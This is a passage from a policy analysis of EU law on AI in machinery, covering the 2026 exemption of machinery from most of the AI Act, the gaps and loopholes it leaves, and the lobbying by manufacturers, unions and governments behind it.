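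A worker in the robot cell will therefore have a good deal of protection. The annex's rules on risk assessment and control systems cover the camera, a notified body must examine it if the network counts as self-evolving, and the employer's duties under workplace law still apply. But the worker will have no assurance that anybody checked the training data for bias, the factory may never learn how often the camera misses people, and the authorities may not hear about accidents in other factories.

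Many EU product rules still apply in Northern Ireland. Its Department for the Economy (2026) concluded that the change affects how manufacturers have AI-enabled machines assessed but does not immediately create new obligations for all machinery.

#### Old standards and old certificates

Most existing machinery standards predate learned safety functions. The European Commission told its expert group in April 2026 that it had nearly finished reviewing about 670 of them for use under the new regulation. It will cite some with restrictions, particularly those that do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. A manufacturer that follows a restricted standard will have to show by other means that its network meets the requirements the standard does not cover.

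The Commission also told the group that a product with an unexpired certificate under the old Machinery Directive must meet any new requirements that apply to it. A manufacturer can get a supplementary certificate covering AI safety, cybersecurity or both, so a camera maker with an old certificate does not have to repeat the whole examination.

#### Borrowed standards

Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation gives AI that follows the AI Act's standards a presumption of conformity until harmonised standards or common specifications for high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP describes this as a solution for the time before the Commission adopts its delegated act.

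The presumption in Article 20(10) covers only the requirements in Machinery Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems", and the annex will contain no such requirements until the delegated act applies. Before then, a manufacturer could at most argue that some existing rules, such as those on self-evolving behaviour, already concern high-risk AI. This argument is weak because the AI Act's high-risk classification for products does not apply until August 2028. Article 20(10) will probably matter most after that date, while manufacturers wait for AI standards written for machines.

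This supports Ståhl and Romani's objection that standards cannot replace law. A manufacturer can follow a data quality standard to show that it has met a data quality requirement, but nobody has to follow the standard while no such requirement exists. Careful firms may follow it anyway, because the work will count toward compliance later.

It is also unclear when the presumption ends. If the first AI standard for machinery covers only logs, a literal reading of the article could mean that its publication in the Official Journal also ends the presumption for data quality and human oversight, although no machinery standard covers them. Replacing the borrowed standards subject by subject makes more sense, and a court would probably read the article that way.

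#### Tests on working machines

In a country that allows real-world tests under Article 60a of the AI Act, a camera might protect people at work before it has passed its conformity assessment. The tests must comply with the Machinery Regulation, except to the extent that its requirements would prevent testing.

The member state must first adopt a framework with a mandatory testing plan, clear accountability and a high level of protection. The people involved must also give informed consent, but this is a weak safeguard in a factory because a worker may find it hard to refuse a test that the employer wants. A sensible framework would require a conventional safety device to keep running alongside the camera during the test.

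### What Article 2(2) removes

Under the amended Article 2(2) of the AI Act, "only" a few articles apply to high-risk AI in machinery. As well as high-risk duties, this excludes Article 4 on AI literacy, Article 5 on banned practices and Article 50 on transparency towards people who deal with AI. All three still apply to AI that is not high-risk.

The plastics-moulding machine's AI, which inspects finished parts for blemishes, is not high-risk, so the factory must take measures to help its staff understand it. Oddly, this literacy duty does not cover a high-risk camera that keeps people in the same factory from being crushed.

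The effect on banned practices is more troubling. Article 5 prohibits AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a camera that only watched workers' faces and reported their moods to management would be illegal. But suppose the manufacturer builds mood reports into the robot-cell camera, and the whole device counts as one high-risk system in machinery. Under the text of Article 2(2), the ban would not apply, so adding a safety function would make a banned product legal.

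This problem should not arise before 2 August 2028. Article 6(1) does not apply to AI in products until then, so no AI is yet high-risk under that provision and Article 2(2) exempts nothing. The bans have applied since February 2025 and cover machinery AI in the meantime. But the ban would stop applying to the camera as soon as the camera became high-risk.

#### Would a court accept this?

Several points support the literal reading. The word "only" is clear, and the original Article 2(2) already had the same structure for products such as cars and aircraft. When the legislature rewrote the paragraph in July 2026, it added several articles to the list but again left out Article 5, even though the same law added new bans to that article. This makes an oversight less likely.

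However, nothing in the amending law suggests that legislators meant to legalise banned practices. Recital 42 presents the move as a way to simplify the rules for machines while keeping protection consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP describes it as removing the "technical obligations" for high-risk AI, which do not include bans on certain practices. A court could also apply the ban without rewriting the text, by treating the mood reporting as a separate AI system that shares a lens with the safety camera.

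A court would probably find a way to uphold the ban. Fining the manufacturer would be harder, because a penalty needs a clear legal basis and the company could point to the word "only". Data protection law would still apply to the workers' images under either reading. The simplest remedy is for the legislature to add Article 5 to the list in Article 2(2) before August 2028.

The loss of Article 50 of the AI Act matters less. That article would, for example, require a voice assistant to disclose that it is AI unless this is obvious. The Machinery Regulation already requires some self-evolving machines, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, and this information is more useful to someone near a robot.

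### Machines under several laws

Manufacturers still have more than one law to follow after the removal of machinery from most of the AI Act. EUROGIP expects that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act for a safety component. That holds for a camera that only detects people, but it is doubtful for one that also scores workers' performance. The EU has settled how to treat that combination only for products in Section A. A cautious manufacturer would treat the scoring software as a separate AI system and apply the AI Act to it from 2 December 2027, which would also preserve the employer's duty to tell workers about it.

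#### Wireless machines

A camera that receives its updates by Wi-Fi is also radio equipment, and the EU's law on radio equipment is still in Section A, so the Wi-Fi connection might make the whole AI Act apply again. Article 6(1c) rules this out only where a product needs third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety.

The robot-cell camera is a harder case because it also needs outside assessment for safety under the Machinery Regulation. If the two laws are read together, the assessment is not "solely" about other risks, so the camera's AI could belong to Section A and Section B at once, and the AI Act has no rule for that. The better reading is to consider each product law separately. Radio equipment law never requires a notified body for its safety requirements, so the camera would be high-risk only through the Machinery Regulation and would stay in Section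 B. This fits the purpose of Article 6(1c), which is to prevent AI from being classed as dangerous because of rules on radio signals.

#### Cybersecurity

Many connected machines also fall under the *Cyber Resilience Act* (European Parliament, 2024), the EU's cybersecurity law for products with digital elements. Its duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties will apply from 11 December 2027 (European Union, 2024). The Machinery Regulation's rules against corruption of safety software apply almost eleven months before that December date. Manufacturers therefore have to work on cybersecurity twice, and the Cyber Resilience Act may require changes to what they did for the Machinery Regulation.

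A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, a rule that the July amendment repeated in Article 42(3) of the AI Act. Machinery no longer benefits from this shortcut, because the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements do not apply to it. The Machinery Regulation has its own shortcut, but only for products with a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity certification scheme. If the Commission copies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation without copying the AI Act's shortcut, it will create duplication that the AI Act had avoided.

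The European standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing EN 50742, a machinery standard on protection against corruption. In April 2026, they hoped to publish it in October and have it cited in the Official Journal before the Machinery Regulation applies in full.

The cybersecurity rules also make the lack of a duty to report accidents look stranger. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a hacker has exploited a flaw in the robot-cell camera, even if nobody was hurt. But if the camera misses a worker because its training images included too few dark coats, the manufacturer may have no duty to report it until August 2028.

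## What manufacturers asked for, and who opposed them

Since 2021, manufacturers' associations have tried to limit the legal duties on AI in machines during negotiations over the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus on AI. They mainly wanted manufacturers to keep assessing their own products and to be subject to one law instead of two. Trade unions, consumer groups and testing companies opposed much of this, although unions and machine builders once backed the same phrase.

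### The Machinery Regulation, 2021 to 2023

Industry groups argued against special rules for AI before the Commission had proposed any. FEM, which represents makers of cranes, forklifts and other handling equipment, said the old Machinery Directive was sufficient for machines with AI. It thought that member states' ideas about machine learning in control systems would not improve safety. Its secretary general, Olivier Janin, urged decision-makers not to act out of "fear of the unknown", as Aggregates Business' *CECE* reported. Orgalim, the federation of Europe's technology industries, said manufacturers had used AI safely for decades.

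The Commission disagreed with the manufacturers. According to European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery* (2023), a report accompanying the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI had already found gaps in EU safety law, particularly in the Machinery Directive. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 listed 25 categories of "high-risk machinery products" and required assessment by a notified body for all of them. The last two categories in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2021) were "software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems" and machinery with embedded AI that ensures safety functions.

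The older list included chainsaws and presses because of what people use them for. The Commission added AI because new ways of designing machines might create high risks whatever the machine's use, according to Recital 45 of the proposal, which appears among the committee amendments that Parltrack (2021) compiled. Becker and colleagues mention another reason, the lack of experience with AI in safety functions. They understood the loss of self-assessment as applying only "for the time being".

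The proposal also contained a rule against overlap. Under Article 9 in the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* (2021), if the AI Act's requirements applied to an AI system in a machine, the Machinery Regulation would cover only the system's safe integration into that machine. For the robot-cell camera, the AI Act would have governed the neural network, and the Machinery Regulation would have governed its connection to the stop circuit. The 2026 amendment almost reverses this division.

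#### What the associations replied

On 4 October 2021, 17 employers' and industry associations published their common priorities. Agence Europe's *‘Machinery’ directive, industry publishes priorities for future regulation* (2021) lists the associations, which include BusinessEurope, Orgalim, CECIMO for machine tools and CECE for construction equipment. They welcomed the change from a directive to a regulation but rejected compulsory outside assessment. Their main reason, in the version on the website of the digital technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2021), was that there was no evidence that certified machines were safer than machines checked by their makers.

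The machine tool makers also disliked the label "high-risk". In CECIMO's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), they argued that it would mislead customers and damage manufacturers' reputations, because EU law already forbids selling a machine unless its maker has eliminated or minimised the risks.

CECE (2021) worried that the proposal's AI entries would cover products that do not learn, because the proposal used the draft AI Act's definition of AI, which then included statistical methods. For example, a satellite navigation receiver uses Kalman filtering, an old technique for combining noisy measurements into a better estimate. If an autonomous digger steers by that estimate, the receiver might count as AI with a safety role. CECE therefore wanted the definition to cover only software "intended to evolve during its lifetime by itself".

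In its position paper that November, DIGITALEUROPE (2021) complained that nearly every safety device now contains software. It asked for the first entry to read "AI systems ensuring safety functions" and for the second to be deleted. This would have removed conventional programs from the list but kept a camera with a frozen neural network, which CECE's wording would also have removed.

| Request | From | Final Machinery Regulation |
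|---|---|---|
| No compulsory outside assessment | The 17 associations | Granted for Part B where suitable standards exist, refused for the six categories in Part A |
| No "high-risk" label | CECIMO and Orgalim | Granted |
| AI entries only for software that evolves | CECE | Largely granted, depending on what "self-evolving" means |
| No entry for machines with built-in AI | DIGITALEUROPE | Refused, but the assessment covers only the safety system that learns |
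| A definition of "safety function" | CECE | Granted in different words |
| Cybersecurity left to a general law | DIGITALEUROPE | Refused |
| 30 months in which the old rules still suffice | DIGITALEUROPE | The old directive applies for 42 months |

#### How governments arrived at "self-evolving"

Like the associations, many governments disliked compulsory outside assessment. According to a November 2021 progress report by the Council of the EU, many member states wanted either to keep self-assessment or to change the list considerably. The report called the requirement a considerable burden, especially for small firms.

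France, which chaired the Council in early 2022, proposed a compromise on 25 February that divided the list into two parts and replaced "software" in the first AI entry with components that have "fully or partially evolving behaviour or logic". The Commission had already used that phrase in its draft safety requirements, but not in its list. The comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Machinery Regulation* (2022) show little agreement about it.

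Denmark, Finland and Germany jointly proposed the term "AI systems" instead. Denmark did not want the Machinery Regulation to create a second definition of AI alongside the AI Act's, and preferred to delete the entry until that law was ready. Czechia also preferred "artificial intelligence" and warned that the French wording "could be misleading and could cause application problems". Italy wanted to go further than the French wording and suggested "self-evolving behaviour or logic implementing own decisions", because it thought only components that could evolve and decide independently belonged on the list.

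The Council kept Italy's term "self-evolving", dropped "own decisions" and added a reference to machine learning. The Czech warning proved right, as manufacturers and notified bodies still disagree about frozen networks. The Danish, Finnish and German wording would have left little room for disagreement, because a frozen network is an AI system. Italy's explanation is good evidence for the narrow reading, but one government's comment on a draft is not legally binding.

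Governments also disagreed about the list itself. Italy suggested abolishing Part A, and Finland had seen no justification for including most of the machines in it. Czechia wanted more products in Part A, including logic units, which process signals from safety sensors, because the safety of the whole machine depends on them. It also wanted to keep some mining machinery there and cited its market surveillance authority's inspections after accidents, a kind of evidence that few participants on either side used.

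The Council agreed its position on 24 June 2022. According to its press release, reproduced in Wired-GOV's *Regulation for safer machinery* (2022), most listed products would keep the option of self-assessment, and the text no longer depended on the AI Act. The final regulation omits the Commission's rule on dividing the work between the two laws, which partly explains the overlap that manufacturers complained about a few years later.

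Riccardo Viaggi, CECE's secretary general, said in its *Machinery Regulation* that "our advocacy is paying off" and credited a small group of member states with stopping the French plans. The Council had introduced compulsory outside assessment only for self-evolving behaviour in certain safety functions. Viaggi still objected that the Commission could add products to the list two years before the rest of the regulation applied.

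That September, the unions ETUC and industriAll Europe wrote to the governments' representatives (ETUC, *Letter to Deputy Permanent Representatives*, 2022). They supported outside assessment and promised to press the Commission to require it for any machine that might endanger workers. On AI, however, they preferred the Council's wording to Parliament's because it gave "a more precise definition of AI technologies". They apparently took the Council's wording to cover machine learning in general, but some manufacturers and their lawyers now rely on it to argue that a fully trained network needs no special assessment.

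Ivan Štefanec, a Slovak conservative, negotiated for Parliament, which had also rejected the "high-risk" label. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 15 December 2022. Agence Europe's *Machinery and equipment, European Parliament and EU Council agree on strengthening rules* reported that six categories would need third-party assessment, including machines with self-evolving behaviour. The deal was not controversial in Parliament, where the responsible committee approved it by 36 votes with one abstention, according to *Ensuring the safety of machines in the digital age* (Ragonnaud, 2022), a briefing that Parliament's research service later updated.

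### The AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The associations made similar requests about the AI Act, with less success. Orgalim (2022) argued in its proposed amendments that the Machinery Directive already guaranteed safe machines, including machines with AI. It wanted to narrow the definition of AI by removing two of the three groups of techniques the Commission had listed. CECE's wording about software that evolves by itself was also a proposed amendment to this definition. The legislature deleted the list of techniques, but the AI Act still covers software that never changes.

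The industry statement *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023) objected that the classification rule in Article 6 reached beyond safety components and safety-relevant software, because it also covered AI that is itself a regulated product. The NLF, or New Legislative Framework, is the common template for EU product laws, with its essential requirements, harmonised standards and assessment modules. The statement added that the AI Act's requirements might duplicate or contradict those in product laws. The final text kept both branches of Article 6(1) and the failure test for safety components.

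The AI Act's list of product laws put those built on the New Legislative Framework in Section A and others, such as those on cars and aircraft, in Section B. The machinery law follows the framework, so it went into Section A.

Manufacturers got most of what they wanted on assessment. Orgalim had warned in 2021 that several assessment procedures might accumulate before a machine was complete. The final AI Act made its requirements part of the product's own assessment, so manufacturers of Section A products had to meet two sets of requirements through a single procedure.

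### The Digital Omnibus on AI, 2025 to 2026

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, mainly to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems and lighten some others. The machinery exemption came later. The draft that governments discussed in February 2026, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), named only the AI Act and the aviation safety regulation as laws to amend. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice by Germany's Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization (KAN), says the machinery amendment was presented at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

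Several governments wanted to keep the law narrow. Denmark thought a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the law's main objective. Finland warned that any complication would push adoption closer to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to start.

Germany wanted more and sent a position paper on 23 October 2025, before the Commission's proposal appeared, and in April 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz told German company heads that he would try to exempt industrial AI from the AI Act where possible, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Ståhl and Romani, both of ETUC, attribute the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

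#### What VDMA proposed

The clearest statement of the industry's request is a short, undated position paper that VDMA wrote during the negotiations. The association demanded that at least the Machinery Regulation move from Section A to Section B. If lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification, it preferred to keep the original AI Act, because a "halfway solution" might create even more confusion.

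The halfway solution it meant was a proposal by the Council presidency, then held by Cyprus. The AI Act would continue to apply to Section A products, but the Commission could limit it through implementing acts wherever a product law had similar requirements for AI. VDMA objected that governments have little power to stop implementing acts. It instead suggested a general rule, modelled on Article 9 of the Machinery Regulation, that the AI Act would not apply to risks that a more specific product law already covered.

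VDMA also wanted a definition of "safety component" that left out danger to property and added a condition from the Machinery Regulation, that the product must be able to work without the component or with an ordinary one in its place. If the condition applied to the whole definition, as VDMA's aim of matching the two laws suggests, a mobile robot's path planner would never be a safety component, however dangerous its mistakes. The final amendment narrowed the definition but kept danger to property and did not add the condition.

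VDMA asked for a guarantee that high-risk status alone would never force a manufacturer to use a notified body. The legislature added such a guarantee to the AI Act for products in Section A, but the same amending law removed machinery from that section.

#### The failed round and the deal of 7 May

Parliament, the Council and the Commission met in late April 2026 but could not reach a deal. Köver (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that they disagreed over how to treat high-risk AI in industries that already had their own safety laws. They tried again the following week and reached a provisional deal at about four in the morning on 7 May.

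Markeviciute reports in an opinion piece, *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives. All eyes turn to Digital Omnibus*, that exemptions for medical devices, toys, lifts, machinery and watercraft had been the most discussed topic of the preceding weeks. Only machinery got an exemption. The outcome for the other four was close to the presidency's proposal, under which the Commission deals with overlaps later through implementing acts.

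VDMA won its main demand but did not get what it wanted on essential requirements. It had opposed wording about changes to them and had pointed lawmakers to those already in the Machinery Regulation. The deal instead requires new ones for high-risk AI.

Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In its press release, it promised "no overlapping rules" for machinery safety.

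#### Why machinery and not the others

The reasons only machinery won an exemption are partly inferred. One likely reason is that the Machinery Regulation was new, already covered machine learning, and let the Commission adopt delegated acts. The legislature could therefore exempt machinery and still specify where the missing safeguards would be set out. This would have been harder for lifts and watercraft, which are covered by directives that each member state has to turn into national law. This reasoning does not explain why toys and medical devices did not get the same exemption, since they have their own regulations.

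Politics probably mattered at least as much. Germany mainly meant machinery when it spoke of industrial AI. The negotiators were also running out of time, because the high-risk duties would start on 2 August unless the postponement became law first. Exempting one sector was a limited concession in return for German support. According to Markeviciute, some member states complained that Germany had not cooperated in good time and blamed it for the imperfect outcome. If they were right, Germany might have won exemptions for more products by asking earlier.

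DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the machinery exemption but called the deal a missed opportunity for medical device makers. It told Bracy that 95% of these makers are start-ups or small and medium-sized firms, and that they will still face overlapping duties under the AI Act and medical device law.

### The argument from duplication

Manufacturers argue that the AI Act should no longer apply to them because machinery law already covers the risks of AI, a second set of rules adds cost without adding safety, and the people who know a sector are best placed to regulate it.

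#### Does machinery law already cover the risks?

The associations stress that machinery law is neutral about technology. The manufacturer must deal with every hazard, whether it comes from a blade or a neural network. DIGITALEUROPE made this argument in 2021 and Orgalim in 2022. It is stronger now because the Machinery Regulation has since added specific rules on self-evolving control systems.

Occupational safety specialists doubted that general requirements were enough. In *Safe machines*, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), of KAN and Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, asked whether the two draft laws contained complete, clear and verifiable requirements on when AI may take over a safety function. A duty to prevent hazardous situations covers the robot-cell camera, but it sets no limit on missed detections.

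Ståhl and Romani go further, writing that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's on data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management. The claim is right about data governance and bias but too strong on cybersecurity, for which the Machinery Regulation has its own rules.

Manufacturers can answer that bias is a matter for machine safety only if it endangers someone, and that it is then a hazard like any other. The second point is legally sound, but in practice it relies on manufacturers finding the bias, and nothing in the current Machinery Regulation requires them to examine the training data for it.

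Orgalim's point about decades of safe use is weaker than it looks. Few machines seem to use AI-based safety systems, and experience with AI that sorts parts or schedules maintenance is poor evidence about the safety of AI that decides whether to stop a robot.

Manufacturers' earlier successful lobbying also weakens their case for removing sectors from the AI Act. In 2021 and 2022 they tried to keep the Machinery Regulation's rules on AI as narrow as possible, and DIGITALEUROPE criticised the draft requirements for machines with evolving behaviour as too prescriptive. One draft requirement was that such machines respond to people through gestures and facial expressions, which is more suitable for humanoid robots than for presses. If "self-evolving" has the narrow meaning that many manufacturers favour, the rules for such machines do not apply to the frozen networks most products use. TÜV AI.Lab,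 the testing companies' laboratory, used this gap to argue against their removal from the AI Act.

The legislature accepted only part of the premise. It moved machinery out but also ordered new AI requirements, which implies that it did not consider the existing ones complete.

#### Do two sets of rules add cost without adding safety?

Most of the cost figures come from Orgalim's *Machinery Proposal* (2021), which opposes compulsory certification. It criticizes the European Commission's impact assessment, which estimated the cost of outside certification at 1% of a machine's price.

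| Figure | Given by | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the machine's price | European Commission | Outside certification | Impact assessment. Orgalim objects that it leaves out staff, logistics, planning and delay |
| €10,000 to €40,000 | Orgalim | One type-examination in some industries | None given |
| 5% to 40% of the machine's value | Orgalim | Products built to one customer's order, such as switchboards | None given |
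| 10 to 15 weeks, or more | Orgalim | Extra time before sale | None given |
| At least several months | DIGITALEUROPE | Delay before sale | None given |

Both sides' figures for the fee could be right. A type-examination covers a design, so the cost per machine depends on how many the firm sells. A €40,000 certificate equals 0.4% of sales if the firm sells 100 presses at €100,000 each, but 40% if it sells a single press built to order at that price. The fee stays below 1% of sales only if the design earns more than €4 million before the certificate expires. This favours specialist firms that sell one camera design for use in hundreds of robot cells over a builder that develops its own camera for one cell.

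Orgalim represents the companies that would pay, and the Commission was defending its own proposal. Orgalim also does not say which firms and industries its ranges are based on, or how many cases. Neither estimate is specific to AI, and a notified body may well charge more to test a neural network without a suitable standard than to check a press.

More importantly, all these figures measure the cost of using a notified body, but manufacturers complained in 2026 about having to obey two laws. The original AI Act would have covered both laws in one assessment. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, said the May deal would reduce recurring administrative costs, but Bracy's report of her statement gives no amount.

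Ståhl and Romani think the exemption was unnecessary because the AI Act already contained mechanisms against duplication. They also point out that manufacturers have given up clear requirements for ones that have not been written yet. Manufacturers can reply that a single procedure would still have left them with two sets of requirements and two definitions of terms such as "safety component" and "substantial modification". That burden is real, but nobody in this debate has quantified it.

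The claim that outside checks add no safety rests on a lack of evidence. Orgalim wrote that no data showed more accidents with self-certified machines, but it did not cite a study that had looked for a difference and found none. The lack of data therefore supports neither side.

Orgalim and CECIMO also argued that notified bodies apply the same standards as manufacturers, so a second check finds little. This is reasonable for a press, whose standards engineers have refined over decades, but not for the robot-cell camera, which has no suitable standard yet. Orgalim answers that notified bodies often struggle to assess new technologies such as AI, that their competence varies considerably, and that authorities have found certified machines that broke the rules. These complaints are serious, but they are as much a reason to improve notified bodies as to avoid them.

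Viaggi called a broad duty to use third-party assessment an "undue present" to notified bodies, and testing companies do have an interest in more testing. But the Czech government, which had no such interest, also wanted an independent check on devices that perform safety functions.

In a September 2025 paper on EU product law in general, VDMA defended self-assessment but suggested taking it away from companies with repeated safety violations. Those companies would then need outside checks, but the proposal would not help with a new kind of camera from a firm with no track record.

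#### Who should write the rules?

CECIMO argued in 2021 that the Commission lacks the technical knowledge to write detailed specifications, and that the standardisation organisations have it because they draw on manufacturers, users, authorities and academics. VDMA's proposal that more specific laws should take precedence over the AI Act follows the same reasoning. For example, an engineer who works with robots would immediately see the danger of letting people override a safety camera.

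Opponents fear that sector rules will be weaker. Agustin Reyna, director general of the consumer organisation BEUC, told Bracy that the deal removed critical AI systems from the rules and allowed delegated acts that could undermine current safeguards. BEUC also criticised the wider power to limit the AI Act for other products, which in Köver's account gives the Commission a back door for deregulation. That power applies only where the product law protects people at least as well. Ståhl and Romani dislike the fragmentation of AI safety rules and want the Commission to publish a timetable with milestones and show how it will carry over each safeguard.

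The deal does not quite give the manufacturers what this premise calls for, because it leaves the new requirements to the Commission. In 2021, CECIMO objected to the Commission writing technical specifications. Requirements are more general than specifications, but a machine builder who distrusted the Commission's expertise in 2021 has little reason to trust it more now.

Manufacturers disagree on whether sector laws are better. In 2021 DIGITALEUROPE wanted to move cybersecurity from the Machinery Regulation into a single law for all products, arguing that separate sector rules would lead to "inconsistent and contradictory requirements". The same reasoning would support one general law on AI. DIGITALEUROPE had also asked for the AI entries in the Machinery Regulation to match the AI Act more closely, yet in May 2026 it applauded the removal of machinery.

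Others in the technology sector focused less on machinery. The Computer & Communications Industry Association called the postponement of the high-risk duties the "bare minimum" and said the deal offered little genuine simplification. Kai Zenner, who advises the German MEP Axel Voss, called the changes positive but minor and thought the EU's digital laws still needed a major overhaul to be coherent.

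Which kind of law a company prefers probably depends on what it sells. A firm that makes only presses benefits from having all its requirements in one product law. A firm that supplies the same person-detecting camera to makers of robot cells and lifts now has to follow the AI Act for the lifts and, from August 2028, a separate set of AI requirements for the robot cells.
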